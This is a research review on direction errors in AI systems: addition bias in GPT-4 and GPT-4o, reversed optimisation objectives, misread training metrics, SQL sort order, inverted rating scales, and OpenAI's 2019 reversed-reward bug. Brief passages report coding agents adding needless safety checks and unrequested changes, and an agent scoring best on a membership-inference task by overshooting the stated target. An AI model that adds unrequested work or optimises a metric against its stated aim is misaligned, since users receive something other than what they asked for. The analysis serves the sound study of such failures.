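Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave people and two OpenAI models the same tasks, adapted from the 2021 experiments. The first task used a four-by-four grid, typed out with an X in each filled square. Participants had to describe how to make the grid symmetrical from left to right and from top to bottom by switching as few squares as possible between filled and empty. In some grids, filling and emptying squares took equally few switches, while in others emptying took fewer.

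The second task was to revise a short summary of a newspaper article. The instructions ruled out a range of lengths around the original, such as 64 to 88 words, so the new summary had to be clearly shorter or longer. In another version of the task, the range was uneven, so a participant could get outside it by cutting six words or adding eighteen.

Uhler and colleagues counted an answer as additive if it ended with more filled squares or more words than the original, whether or not it solved the problem. They also varied the verb, using "change" or "edit" in some instructions and "improve" in others. The summary task resembles a request with a missing direction, because the length had to change and the instructions didn't specify which way. But either direction was acceptable, so no answer could go in the wrong one.

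The first study compared answers from 588 people with 680 answers from GPT-4. Overall, 57.0% of the people's answers were additive, compared with 70.7% of GPT-4's. Each row below shows how the share of additive answers shifted when one feature of the task changed.

| Task | What changed | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | removing became easier | 66% → 29% | 54% → 69% |
| Summary | removing became easier | 57% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
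| Grid | "change" became "improve" | 63% → 61% | 46% → 55% |
| Summary | "edit" became "improve" | 65% → 73% | 76% → 96% |

People removed more often when removing was easier, but GPT-4 removed less often. The word "improve" made GPT-4 much more likely to lengthen the summary. The other three differences between verbs were small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-4's overall figure combines very different results from different tasks. About 85% of its summaries were additive, but only 56% of its grids were. Both grid experiments included a condition in which the verb was "change" and adding and removing took equal effort. In this plainest version of the task, GPT-4 showed no lean towards adding, which it did in 85 of 170 cases across the two experiments, whereas people added in 82 of 127, or 65%.

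The second study compared 1,080 answers from GPT-4o, a later model, with answers from 751 people. This time Uhler and colleagues paired each verb with each level of effort. They also repeated the verb four times in the instructions to make it harder to miss. People's answers were additive 54.2% of the time, and GPT-4o's 96.2%.

| Condition | People, grid | GPT-4o, grid | People, summary | GPT-4o, summary |
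|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Change", equal effort | 71% | 94% | 55% | 99% |
| "Change", removing easier | 38% | 95% | 42% | 88% |
| "Improve", equal effort | 67% | 97% | 69% | 99% |
| "Improve", removing easier | 43% | 98% | 56% | 100% |

In the grid task, GPT-4o almost always added, regardless of the verb or whether adding or removing was easier. In the summary task, it shortened more often when removing was easier, but only if the verb was "change". With "improve", it lengthened the summary in 269 of 270 attempts. People also lengthened summaries more often when asked to "improve" them, 63% of the time compared with 48%.

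The lean towards adding in the grid task doesn't come from failed attempts, in which a model might add because it doesn't understand the task. GPT-4 solved almost none of the grids, but GPT-4o also drew its finished grids, and 61% to 73% of the drawings were correct, depending on the condition. Of the 354 correct drawings, 95% were additive, compared with 47% of 255 correct answers from people. Too few summaries were correct for the same check. GPT-4o met the length rule at most 8% of the time, and it usually failed by adding too few words to get out of the forbidden range.

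The grids started with more empty squares than filled ones, which made adding more likely. Fischer and colleagues had criticized the original study for the same reason. But people worked on the same grids, so the imbalance can't easily explain why GPT-4o added so much more often than they did.

### Other models, and some that removed

Uhler and colleagues tested models from one company. An earlier study, *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024), tested models from several companies, though all of those models now have successors. It found a lean towards adding in most tasks, with some striking exceptions.

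In one task, the models were given a tower of five Lego bricks and another of four, and had to make them the same height using the fewest pieces. They could do this by adding a brick or removing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, added a brick in all 1,000 attempts, while Llama 3.1 70B, released by Meta the same year, removed one 98% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one in 76% of its valid answers. The wording may partly explain these results, because "using the fewest pieces" can mean making the fewest changes or ending up with the fewest bricks, and the second reading favours removal.

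The starting recipe also made a large difference. Santagata and De Nobili asked three models to improve a soup recipe and varied the number of ingredients. With five ingredients, each model suggested only additions in at least 99.9% of answers. With 50, that share fell to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3% for Claude and zero for Llama, although many answers still added one thing while removing another. A sensible cook would behave the same way, because a soup of broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning could use something more, while one with tofu, pumpkin, mint and radishes probably has enough in it. In the notation of the first section, value peaks at some number of ingredients, and the models seemed to respond to whether the recipe was below or above that peak.

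The models also handled an out-of-place ingredient well. When a ham and cheese sandwich recipe included banana, Claude and Llama almost always just took the banana out. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually took it out and added something else.

The results for summaries are the hardest to reconcile with Uhler and colleagues' findings. Santagata and De Nobili had models summarise a passage about the Roman Empire and then improve the summary. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened its own summary 98% of the time and Claude did so 59% of the time, while Mistral 7B, a small model, lengthened its own 59% of the time. When told that someone else had written the summary, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened it only 62% of the time and Mistral lengthened it 75% of the time. In Uhler and colleagues' study, GPT-4o lengthened nearly every summary it was asked to improve. The two studies used different models, starting texts and rules. Uhler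 and colleagues' summary was only about 76 words long, and models were not allowed to keep it near that length. A model might reasonably lengthen a very short summary and cut a longer one.

### Do preference models reward length?

For preference training, many developers first build a *preference model*, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. They then adjust the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If the preference model gives higher scores to longer answers, the language model will learn to write them.

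*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 paper, found that preference models and AI judges had a modest preference for wordier answers, choosing them 60.1% of the time. Their preference for answers with visible structure, such as lists, was far stronger, at 89.5%. The paper traces these preferences partly to accidental patterns in the training data, which ordinary preference training magnifies. One remedy it tests is adding examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature is explicitly marked as worse.

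*BiasScope* (2026) describes similar habits in language models that grade other models' answers. These judges can favour a detailed, explanatory answer over a short one that is just as correct. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of models rewriting arguments to improve them, raises the possibility that a model will assume a long text is already good and change little of it.

A small preference in the training data could become a large one in a model. Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A model that learns to give the answer people are more likely to pick will choose the longer one every time. Something like this might explain why GPT-4o's figure is 96% when people's is 54%, but nobody has shown that it does. Preference training also doesn't always make a model lengthen what it edits, as the shorter summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude show.

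A tendency to write long answers is also different from a tendency to choose higher numbers. For example, a model can turn a thermostat down and write four paragraphs explaining why.

### Code edits by current models

All the experiments on addition bias described above used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured how far models' answers shift towards known human biases. On average, every model shifted in the opposite direction, except on anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards a number seen earlier. Models that reason at length before answering were no less biased than similar models that don't. These averages cover a range of biases, so they don't show what current models do when they could either add or remove, but they are a good reason not to assume that newer models share GPT-4o's lean towards adding.

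The best recent evidence on adding comes from programming, where every edit leaves a record of the lines it changed. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' and developers' patches, the sets of changes made to fix a problem, on 500 Python tasks from real projects, known as SWE-bench Verified. It reports that the agents' patches are consistently longer and lists several possible reasons, such as wordy code, needless safety checks and changes that nobody requested. Despite their length, about 20% of the agents' successful patches lacked some function that the developers' version had.

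The additions in a longer patch could be useless, or they could be useful ones that the developer didn't bother with. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) checked this on 7,660 successful patches from 18 recent models. They undid each block of changes in turn and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

On SWE-bench Verified, AI models add more than developers do, but most of the addition is material that a reviewer may well want. Goel and colleagues found that the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, with tests making up 61% of the extra edits and documentation 13%. The added tests caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted. In working code alone, the typical model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developers. On average, 88.7% of the blocks of code in a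 model's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. When the researchers also checked for useful behaviour that the tests miss, the developers were ahead by 4.5 points.

By contrast, 58% of the extra edits were code on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. However, developers' patches for these tasks contained about as large a share of unneeded code as the models' patches did.

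*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that coding agents proposed to make real software run faster. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the proposals that the software's maintainers accepted, compared with 15% in those they rejected. The difference held among changes by the same agent and among changes within the same project. Maintainers may prefer changes that clear away old code, or easier problems may need less new code.

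Both groups added far more lines than they deleted, but this doesn't make them biased towards adding. The agents' most common remedy was caching, which takes extra code to store a result so that the program doesn't have to compute it again. The agents were adding lines to reduce the running time.

### What could cause the lean

The experiments show that some models add more often than people do on some tasks, but not why. Uhler and colleagues examined only the models' answers, and they warn that people and models can give similar answers for different reasons.

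The best evidence that training text is a cause of this lean is that the models' behavior partly matches patterns in English. "Improve" is associated with adding more strongly than "change" is. GPT-3 reproduced that difference, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o lengthened summaries more often when told to "improve" them. If the lean came only from a general preference for long answers, the verb shouldn't matter so much.

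But the verb made no reliable difference in the grid task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B also both learned from vast amounts of English, so if the statistics of English were the whole explanation, they should not have made opposite choices with the Lego towers. Preference training, the exact wording and the starting material could all contribute to the models' choices. Winter and colleagues face a similar puzzle with people, whose language may reflect a habit of adding or help to create it.

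Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help identify the cause. If the model already added 96% of the time before this training, the cause would have to be in the text or the task. If it began to favour adding only afterwards, preference training would be the most likely cause.

### When a lean becomes an error

A lean towards adding is harmless when adding and removing work equally well, as when a model evens up two Lego towers by adding a brick instead of removing one.

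A strong lean can be the best policy. Suppose 60% of the people who say "adjust the thermostat" want more heat, and an assistant has no other evidence and can't ask. If it always chooses "up", it will be right 60% of the time. If it chooses "up" in 60% of cases to match the split among users, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So GPT-4o's 96% isn't necessarily worse than people's 54%, even though it is further from an even split. The right default depends on what users want, which the experiments on adding didn't measure.

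A lean does become a problem when a model keeps it despite evidence against it. In the grid task, the instructions asked for as few switches as possible. When emptying squares took fewer switches, people's additive answers to the "change" version fell from 71% to 38%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 95% when they should have fallen too. Even so, GPT-4o's additive answers were an inefficient way to do what the user wanted, which is different from moving a quantity the wrong way.

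Adding and increasing are also different things in everyday life. Adding ice makes a drink colder, and adding insulation lowers a heating bill. An assistant with a strong habit of adding things could still turn a thermostat either way, because neither choice adds anything to the room.

Santagata and De Nobili came closest to testing a preference for larger numbers. They gave models two numbers between 1 and 10 and asked which basic operation to perform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose addition or multiplication 66% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B 69%. Since the question gave no purpose, no answer could be wrong, and addition may just be the default answer. A test for wrong-direction errors needs a quantity the user wants to reduce, such as an error rate, so that a model that simply favours "more" will get it wrong.

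## Whether models know which way is better for a metric

A model can easily infer that "optimise the error rate" means "minimise the error rate". For other metrics, it is harder to tell whether "optimise" means "maximise" or "minimise".

A model may not know a metric at all, for example if it is a company's own index that appears in no published text. A metric's name can also mislead. The Brier score, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened, is better when it is lower, even though the word "score" suggests the opposite. Software can also reverse a metric's usual direction. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, treats higher scores as better, so it reports some errors as negative numbers. A program that scores −2 is then better than one that scores −5, because its error is smaller.

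Which direction is better for a metric can also depend on the setting. A marketing team wants more people to click the links in its emails, while a security team that sends fake phishing emails to test its staff wants fewer. Both might ask a model to "optimise the click rate". A definition of the metric would help with the company's index and the Brier score, but click rate means the same thing to both teams, so the model has to know who is asking, or why.

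Finally, some metrics, such as room temperature, are best somewhere in the middle. For these, both "maximise" and "minimise" are wrong, and the model needs a target value.

### From a word problem to an objective

In optimisation modelling, a person or a language model rewrites a problem as mathematics, and a program called a solver then finds the best answer. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (Astorga, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the rewriting into four steps, each of which builds on the ones before it. The model first chooses the known quantities and the decisions to make. It then writes the objective, which is the quantity to make as large or as small as possible. In the last two steps, it adds the constraints, first the equations and then the inequalities.

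Take a café that wants the highest profit from two kinds of sandwich. A regular sandwich costs $1 to make and sells for $4, while a special one costs $3 and sells for $7. (The prices come from an example in Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *NLData2Opt*; the rest is invented.) A special uses one and a half times as much bread, and the café has enough bread for 120 regular sandwiches. If x is the number of regular sandwiches and y the number of specials, the problem becomes:

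maximise (4 − 1)x + (7 − 3)y, subject to x + 1.5y ≤ 120.

The best plan is to make 120 regular sandwiches, for a profit of $360. Using all the bread for specials would give 80 sandwiches and $320.

A model can get the direction wrong here in two ways. If it writes "minimise" instead of "maximise", the solver will recommend making nothing, and someone will probably notice. If it keeps "maximise" but adds the costs instead of subtracting them, the objective becomes 5x + 10y. The solver then recommends 80 specials, which looks like a reasonable plan but loses the café $40.

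Even the first mistake can produce a plausible plan. Suppose the café has promised a customer at least 40 sandwiches. With the objective reversed, the solver will recommend exactly 40 regular ones, which looks reasonable. The solver won't reveal the mistake, because it only finds the best answer to the problem it receives. Astorga and colleagues note that solvers can assess whether an answer is optimal, but that it remains hard to judge whether the mathematics matches the intended problem.

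The word "minimise" isn't enough to identify an error either. Astorga and colleagues write the general form of every problem as a minimisation, so a modeller maximises a profit by minimising the profit multiplied by −1. A correct formulation of the café's problem can therefore begin with "minimise", as long as the sign of the profit has changed too. A model that changes only the word or only the sign reverses the objective.

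This conversion can happen again when the mathematics becomes computer code. Astorga and colleagues used a fixed program for that step instead of a language model, which removed one opportunity for error. The program handled all the problems in their experiments, though they expect harder ones to need something more sophisticated.

### Reversed objectives in practice

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, list 83 kinds of mistake that language models can make in optimisation modelling. Three of them reverse a direction:

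| Mistake | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong optimisation direction | The whole objective is backwards | A plan for buying electricity maximises the cost |
| Wrong sign on one term | Part of the objective rewards what it should penalise | A warehouse plan subtracts the penalty for running out of stock |
| Wrong direction in the code | The mathematics is right but the program does the opposite | The formula minimises cost and the program maximises it |

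They consider a wrong sign on one term harder to spot than a missing term, because a reader checking that the term is there will find it. (Choosing a related but different measure, such as the total length of all delivery routes instead of the longest route, counts as a separate mistake.)

To find out how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues had 13 language models formulate the same 484 problems. Experts checked all 6,292 results and found a mistake in the objective in 92 (1.5%). These include other objective mistakes, such as missing costs and wrong units, so reversed objectives must be rarer still. But the experts counted wrong directions in the code among the 675 implementation mistakes and didn't record how many there were, so the total number of reversed directions is unknown.

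The mistakes were also concentrated in a few models. ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained specially for optimisation problems, made 35 of the 92. The nine general-purpose models together made 38 in 4,356 attempts. Li and colleagues left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the problems were too easy for them to produce enough mistakes to study. Current models probably reverse the objective very rarely on problems like these.

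The experts kept only problems whose wording was clear enough to model without serious ambiguity. If a problem asks for the lowest cost and an AI model maximises it, the AI model has failed to follow a stated instruction. These results therefore don't show how well AI models infer a direction that nobody stated.

### Catching a reversed objective

A final answer can be right even when the formulation is wrong. The experts found mistakes in 1.0% to 31.1% of the formulations that gave the correct value, depending on the model. A reversed objective still gives the right answer when the constraints allow only one result. If the café has to make exactly 40 regular sandwiches and nothing else, maximizing its profit and minimizing it give the same value.

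Li and colleagues therefore built a checker, OptArgus, that compares the original description, the mathematics and the code. A coordinating agent sends each case to specialist agents for the objective, the decisions, the constraints or the code, and the system combines their findings into a short report. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to a single language model with one long prompt. Both versions used DeepSeek-V3.2.

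| Test | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulations with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted mistakes with the right broad category named first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted mistakes with the exact kind named first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 for objective mistakes in real model outputs | 0.404 | 0.541 |

The researchers planted one mistake in each of 1,266 formulations. The middle rows combine 58 kinds of mistake, so they don't show how often either checker recognised a reversed objective, which could be easier to recognise than, say, a cost attached to the wrong month. F1 combines the share of the checker's alarms that were right with the share of the real mistakes that it found. If the two shares were equal, an F1 of 0.541 would mean that each was 54.1%.

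Without detailed instructions about what to look for, OptArgus's F1 for objective mistakes fell from 0.541 to 0.020. Splitting the work among several specialist agents wasn't enough to make them good at checking objectives.

One instruction in the single-prompt version tells the checker not to reinterpret a stated "minimise profit" as "maximise profit" on business intuition alone. This is sensible if the wording is deliberate. An analyst might want the lowest profit a company could make under its existing contracts, to see how bad a year could get. But "minimise profit" may also be a slip by whoever wrote the problem, and then following it gives the user the opposite of what they want. A person would probably ask which was meant, but the checker can't ask and is told to follow the wording.

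### A score that combines direction with everything else

NLData2Opt tests optimisation modelling when some of the numbers are missing. In one version of its problems, the model must calculate values such as profit from other figures, as in the café example. Liu and colleagues count a formulation as correct if it has the right type of objective (maximise or minimise) and the right types of constraint ("at most", "at least" or "equal to").

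| Model | Textbook problems (NLP4LP) | Easier problems (Mamo) | Harder problems (Mamo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 58.7% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 53.3% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with extra training | 37.5% | 84.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A formulation fails if even one constraint has the wrong type or if there are too many constraints, and Liu and colleagues observed models adding false ones. It is therefore very unlikely that good models choose the wrong direction about half the time, as these figures might suggest. GPT-4o mini's zeros also can't plausibly come from confusion about direction, because choosing between "maximise" and "minimise" at random would have given the right direction about half the time.

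The score can also reject formulations that mean the same thing as the reference answer. "Minimise the negative of profit" is equivalent to "maximise profit", but its objective type doesn't match the reference. This may partly explain why a very small model with extra training beat Claude Opus 4.6 by almost 30 points on the easier problems. The small model may have learned to write formulations in the expected form, though the experiment doesn't test this.

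The descriptions also state the objective. Liu and colleagues used a language model to separate each problem's text from its data, and they told it to explain the objective clearly. So a model that chose the wrong direction here would again be failing to follow the description.

The benchmark's three main scores reveal even less about direction. One counts the parts of a formulation, such as variables, constraints and objectives. A reversed objective is still one objective, so it loses no points. Another runs the program and gives partial credit according to how close the final value is to the right one:

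score = 1 − |value found − correct value| / |correct value|, with a minimum of 0.

In the café example, the correct value is $360. With a promise of 40 sandwiches, the reversed objective gives $120 and scores 0.33. With a promise of 110 sandwiches, it gives $330 and scores 0.92, even though the solver was minimizing profit. The score is a useful measure of how much money the error costs in this case, but it isn't enough to identify the error.

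The third score comes from another language model, which compares the formulation with a reference answer. Its prompt lists the constraints and the data values as things to check, but not the direction of the objective. A good judge might still notice a reversed objective, but the test would be more informative if it reported the choice between maximising and minimising as a separate result.

### Who tells a machine-learning agent what "better" means?

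Machine-learning agents write a program, run it, look at the result and try to improve it. They have to know whether a new result is better than the last, so someone or something has to specify whether higher or lower values of the metric are better.

AIDE, an agent that searches through many versions of a program, can get the direction from a language model. In its open-source code, the model reads the output of each run and fills in a short form. The form's "lower_is_better" field is true for metrics such as squared error and false for metrics such as accuracy. This lets the agent work on a new task without anyone setting the direction, but the search then depends on the model's knowledge of the metric.

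Asking the model which direction is better after every run gives it many chances to make a mistake. If it chose the wrong direction in 1% of runs, and each mistake were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands a metric once will probably misunderstand it the same way again. Asking once, checking the answer and storing it would remove the occasional mistakes but not the consistent misunderstanding.

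The other approach is to fix the direction in advance. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight research tasks. A higher value is better in five of them, such as classifying images from only a few examples, and a lower value is better in the other three. The scoring rule then takes the agent's highest or lowest result, depending on the task, so the final score doesn't depend on the agent's own judgment of which way is better.

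### A fixed direction can be wrong too

One of the eight tasks shows that people can also oversimplify a metric. The agent has to protect a model against *membership inference*, an attack meant to determine whether a particular example was in the model's training data. The metric is the attack's AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random training example as more likely to be training data than a random example from outside the training set. An AUC of 1 means the attack always ranks the two correctly. The defender wants an AUC of 0.5, which means the attack does no better than chance.

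Zou and colleagues tell agents to bring the AUC down towards 0.5. But the results table treats lower values as better without stopping at 0.5:

| Program | Attack AUC | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| AI Scientist with GPT-5 | 0.491 | 0.009 |
| AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.481 | 0.019 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1 | 0.489 | 0.011 |

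An AUC of 0.175 is the best result in the table under the benchmark's rule but the worst for the stated aim. An attack with that AUC gets the order wrong 82.5% of the time, so an attacker who reversed every ranking would be right 82.5% of the time. The original attack was right 81.1% of the time against the unprotected starting point. The winning program therefore seems to have made the usual version of the attack fail while leaving the training data slightly more exposed.

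AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in four of the eight tasks, including this one. If the table were scored by distance from 0.5, the same agent with GPT-5 would win this task instead. Even that ranking might be unfair, because the table shows only the lowest AUC each agent reached. An agent may also have written a program with an AUC much closer to 0.5, which the table would leave out.

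The remedy is to change the metric before choosing a direction. The distance |AUC − 0.5| is better when it is lower, whichever side of 0.5 the AUC is on. Zou and colleagues do this in their fairness task, which measures the absolute difference between groups. Without the absolute value, a program could keep improving its score by treating one group worse and worse.

The same change would help a language model that has to declare whether lower is better. For the raw AUC in this task, neither true nor false is correct, so a third option, "closer to a target", would at least make a correct answer possible.

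### Reading the metrics of a training run

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that recent models misread metrics. It describes a system in which language models manage the reinforcement learning of other language models, a kind of training that rewards good answers. One agent reads the metrics from a training run, diagnoses any problems and proposes settings for the next run.

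Fang and colleagues report that even the latest models frequently misinterpret the metrics and settings used in this kind of training. Their main example is two metrics with similar names. One measures how often the training method "clips" an update to stop the model from changing too much at once. The other, "response_length/clip_ratio", measures how many answers were cut off at the length limit. If the second number is high, a sensible remedy is to allow longer answers, but an agent that confuses it with the first may instead change how cautiously the model learns.

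Here the agent misidentifies the quantity, which is closer to a wrong-quantity error than a wrong-direction error. Fang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, or give an example of a model that identified a metric correctly but treated the wrong direction as better. Their observation is good evidence that names can mislead capable models, but weaker evidence that the same models would choose the wrong direction once they had identified the metric.

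To prevent misreadings, the researchers added written descriptions of 12 metrics to the agents' prompts. The descriptions show how few training metrics have one direction that is always good:

| Metric | What it measures | Healthy behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | How good the answers are | Rising |
| KL loss | How far the model has moved from an earlier version | Small and stable |
| Gradient norm | The strength of the learning signal | Neither very high nor very low |
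| Entropy | How varied the model's choices are | Falling while rewards rise |

Entropy is the hardest of these to judge, because whether a decrease is good depends on the rewards. If entropy falls while rewards rise, the model is settling on answers that work, but if both fall, it is losing variety and gaining nothing. Similarly, a separate instruction treats an increase in KL loss as acceptable if rewards are stable.

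So the agent needs to know which metric is the goal and which are only symptoms. The prompt tells it to judge success by rewards and validation scores, which measure performance on examples kept out of training. It should use the other metrics for diagnosis.

Agents still benefit from seeing more than the reward. In a smaller experiment on music-theory questions, Fang and colleagues hid everything else from the agents, and the trained model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. Accuracy also depended on which language model ran the search. It was 61.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 55.5% with Sonnet 4.6, and 39.5% with Haiku 4.5. Ordinary training with no search reached 44.0%, which was better than the result with Haiku. However, the experiment doesn't show how many of the bad decisions behind these differences came from misreading a metric.

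### The direction of a goal and the direction of a setting

An agent can know which way a metric should move without knowing which way to change a setting. In one of Fang and colleagues' longer runs, the goal was always a higher validation score. The agent first made training more conservative by changing five settings at once, and the score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It later concluded that the updates had become too conservative and loosened five settings together, and the score rose to 83.0%.

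The agent had changed the settings in a bad direction and corrected this by measuring the result. It could do so because it knew that a higher validation score was better. If it had thought that a lower score was better, the same measurements would have led it to keep going in the bad direction. Experiments can therefore correct a wrong belief about a setting, but not a wrong belief about the goal.

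This distinction matters when a request names a setting instead of a goal. Someone who says "adjust the learning rate" wants whatever rate makes the model perform best, and that rate can change during training. Across four tasks, Fang and colleagues found that the best strategies mostly moved the learning rate up and down, while limits on answer length tended to increase from one stage to the next. An agent that followed the memorised convention "lower the learning rate over time" would often have been wrong.

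### Lipophilicity: higher for one drug, lower for another

Drug design provides a good example of a metric whose direction depends on the purpose. *Lipophilicity* is a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water. Chemists often measure it by shaking a compound with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and comparing the concentrations in the two layers:

logP = log₁₀(concentration in octanol / concentration in water).

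A logP of 0 means the concentrations are equal, and a logP of 2 means the compound is 100 times as concentrated in the octanol.

A drug usually needs some lipophilicity to pass through cell membranes, which are fatty. With too much, it may dissolve poorly in water, stick to proteins it wasn't meant to affect, or break down too quickly in the liver. Chemists therefore often want an intermediate value.

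Suppose a team thinks a logP of about 2.5 would suit its drug. If its current compound has a logP of 0.5, the compound is only about three times as concentrated in octanol as in water, and the team wants a higher value. If the compound has a logP of 5.5, it is more than 300,000 times as concentrated in octanol, and the team wants a lower value. "Optimise the logP" means raise it in the first case and lower it in the second, although the drug and the target logP are the same.

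The desired value can also depend on the disease. A team working on a brain disease needs its drug to get into the brain, and greater lipophilicity, measured by logP, often helps. A team working on hay fever may want to keep its drug out of the brain, because some older antihistamines make people drowsy when they get in. If both teams start from the same compound with a logP of 2, the first might reasonably want to raise it and the second to lower it. Even a model that knows all the chemistry can't tell which change is wanted unless it knows which disease the team is working on.

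An instruction such as "increase the logP of this molecule" states the direction, so it is a good test of whether a model can edit molecules but doesn't test whether the model can infer what the chemist wants. Counting any higher logP as an improvement doesn't test inference either. A model that always raised the number would get full marks, even on a compound that was already far too lipophilic. To test inference, the instruction would have to describe the drug's purpose and leave out "increase" and "decrease".

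The model also has to be able to do the chemistry. In Fang and colleagues' main experiments, a small Qwen3 model scored zero on six molecule-optimisation tasks with every training method they used. They attribute this to its inability to write valid SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text. Such a model will fail whether or not it knows which property should go up. A fully specified control, which gives the model the same task with the direction stated, would show that the failure has another cause.

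### Which end of the list comes first?

A database query that sorts its results also needs a direction. A manager who asks for "customers by total spending" hasn't said whether the largest or smallest totals should come first. Largest first is a sensible default, because people who look at totals of sales, visits or points usually care most about the big ones and may not read to the end of a long list.

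SQL, the standard language for database queries, has the opposite default. "ORDER BY total" puts the smallest total first unless the writer adds "DESC", for descending, which puts the largest first. A model can therefore understand what the manager wants and still produce the wrong order by leaving out one word.

Sorting in the wrong direction matters more when the query returns only part of the list. If it returns the whole list, the manager sees the right customers in the wrong order and can scroll to the bottom. If she asked for only five, she gets the five who spent the least, and the result may not look wrong, especially if she doesn't know the customers by name.

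The default order also depends on the quantity. Runners' times should usually start with the lowest and deadlines with the earliest. A verb or adjective in the request can override these defaults. "Show branches by total complaints" probably means most complaints first, because a plain list should start with what the reader most needs to see, and the manager is looking for problems. "Show the best branches by total complaints" means fewest first, because fewer complaints are better. A model that always sorted totals from largest to smallest would get the second request backwards.

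Dr.Spider, a 2023 set of tests for programs that turn questions into SQL, covers a simpler case, in which the question states the direction. Some of its questions reverse the sort order, so that a request for the highest values becomes a request for the lowest. This can expose a program that has learned to write "DESC" regardless of the question. The systems in the original study have long since been replaced, and a new test, with questions like the manager's, would be needed to show which order current models use when nobody specifies one.

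### Rating scales that run the other way

Language models often grade the work of other models, and a grade has a direction too. A higher number is better on most scales, but in German schools 1 is the best mark and 6 is the worst, and in a ranking first place is better than tenth.

A judge that used a 0-to-10 scale backwards would turn every score s into 10 − s, so an excellent answer would get a 1 instead of a 9. The average might not reveal this, because if half the answers deserved a 9 and half a 1, it would be 5 either way. Comparing the judge's scores with people's would show the problem, because the judge would give low scores to the answers people liked.

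Liu and colleagues made such a comparison for the judge in NLData2Opt, a version of GPT-4o mini. They scored 108 formulations by hand, using the same instructions as the judge, and found a rank correlation of 0.39 between their scores and the judge's. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the formulations in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The judge's ratings were therefore noisy, but they tended to be higher when the human scores were higher. Reversing every rating would have given a correlation of −0.39.

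They also tested whether the judge's scores changed when they introduced spelling mistakes, added line breaks and replaced some verbs and adjectives in its prompt. The scores typically varied by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the judge's average scores were fairly stable under changes that shouldn't matter. The test doesn't show what would happen if they changed the meaning of the scale, because 10 was the best score in every version.

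Changing the order of a rubric, the list that explains what each score means, is different from reversing the scale. A rubric can start with "10: fully correct" and end with "0: completely wrong", or list the same levels from 0 to 10, and each score means the same thing either way. If a judge gives higher scores when the top level comes first, it has a bias towards whatever it reads first, and its scores will shift but not reverse. On a reversed scale, 0 means "fully correct". A judge that handles both rubric orders well could still fail on the reversed scale if it has learned to give good work high numbers and doesn't follow the rubric closely enough.

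## What happens when a system optimises in the wrong direction

A judge that reads its rating scale backwards gives an answer the wrong grade but doesn't change the answer. If another system learns from those grades, its answers get worse as it keeps moving towards whatever scores well, so a reversed sign can do far more harm than turning a thermostat the wrong way once.

The clearest examples come from a programming bug, a wrong label and a mistaken assumption about uncertainty. They show the harm a wrong sign can cause, but none of them began with a model misreading a request, so they don't show how often models infer the wrong direction from one.

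### OpenAI's reversed reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. People read four continuations of a passage and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, called a reward model, and then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that this model scored highly.

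Nonsense can also score highly, so the researchers added a penalty for text unlike what the original model would write. When they left the penalty out of a similar experiment, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The instructions told the people rating GPT-2's text to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. A change to the code then introduced a bug that reversed the reward, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

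The output was fluent and consistently bad because the reward model still worked. It had learned which continuations people liked least as well as which they liked most, so its reversed scores were a good guide to the worst ones. If the bug had replaced the scores with random numbers, GPT-2 would have had no reason to favour explicit text.

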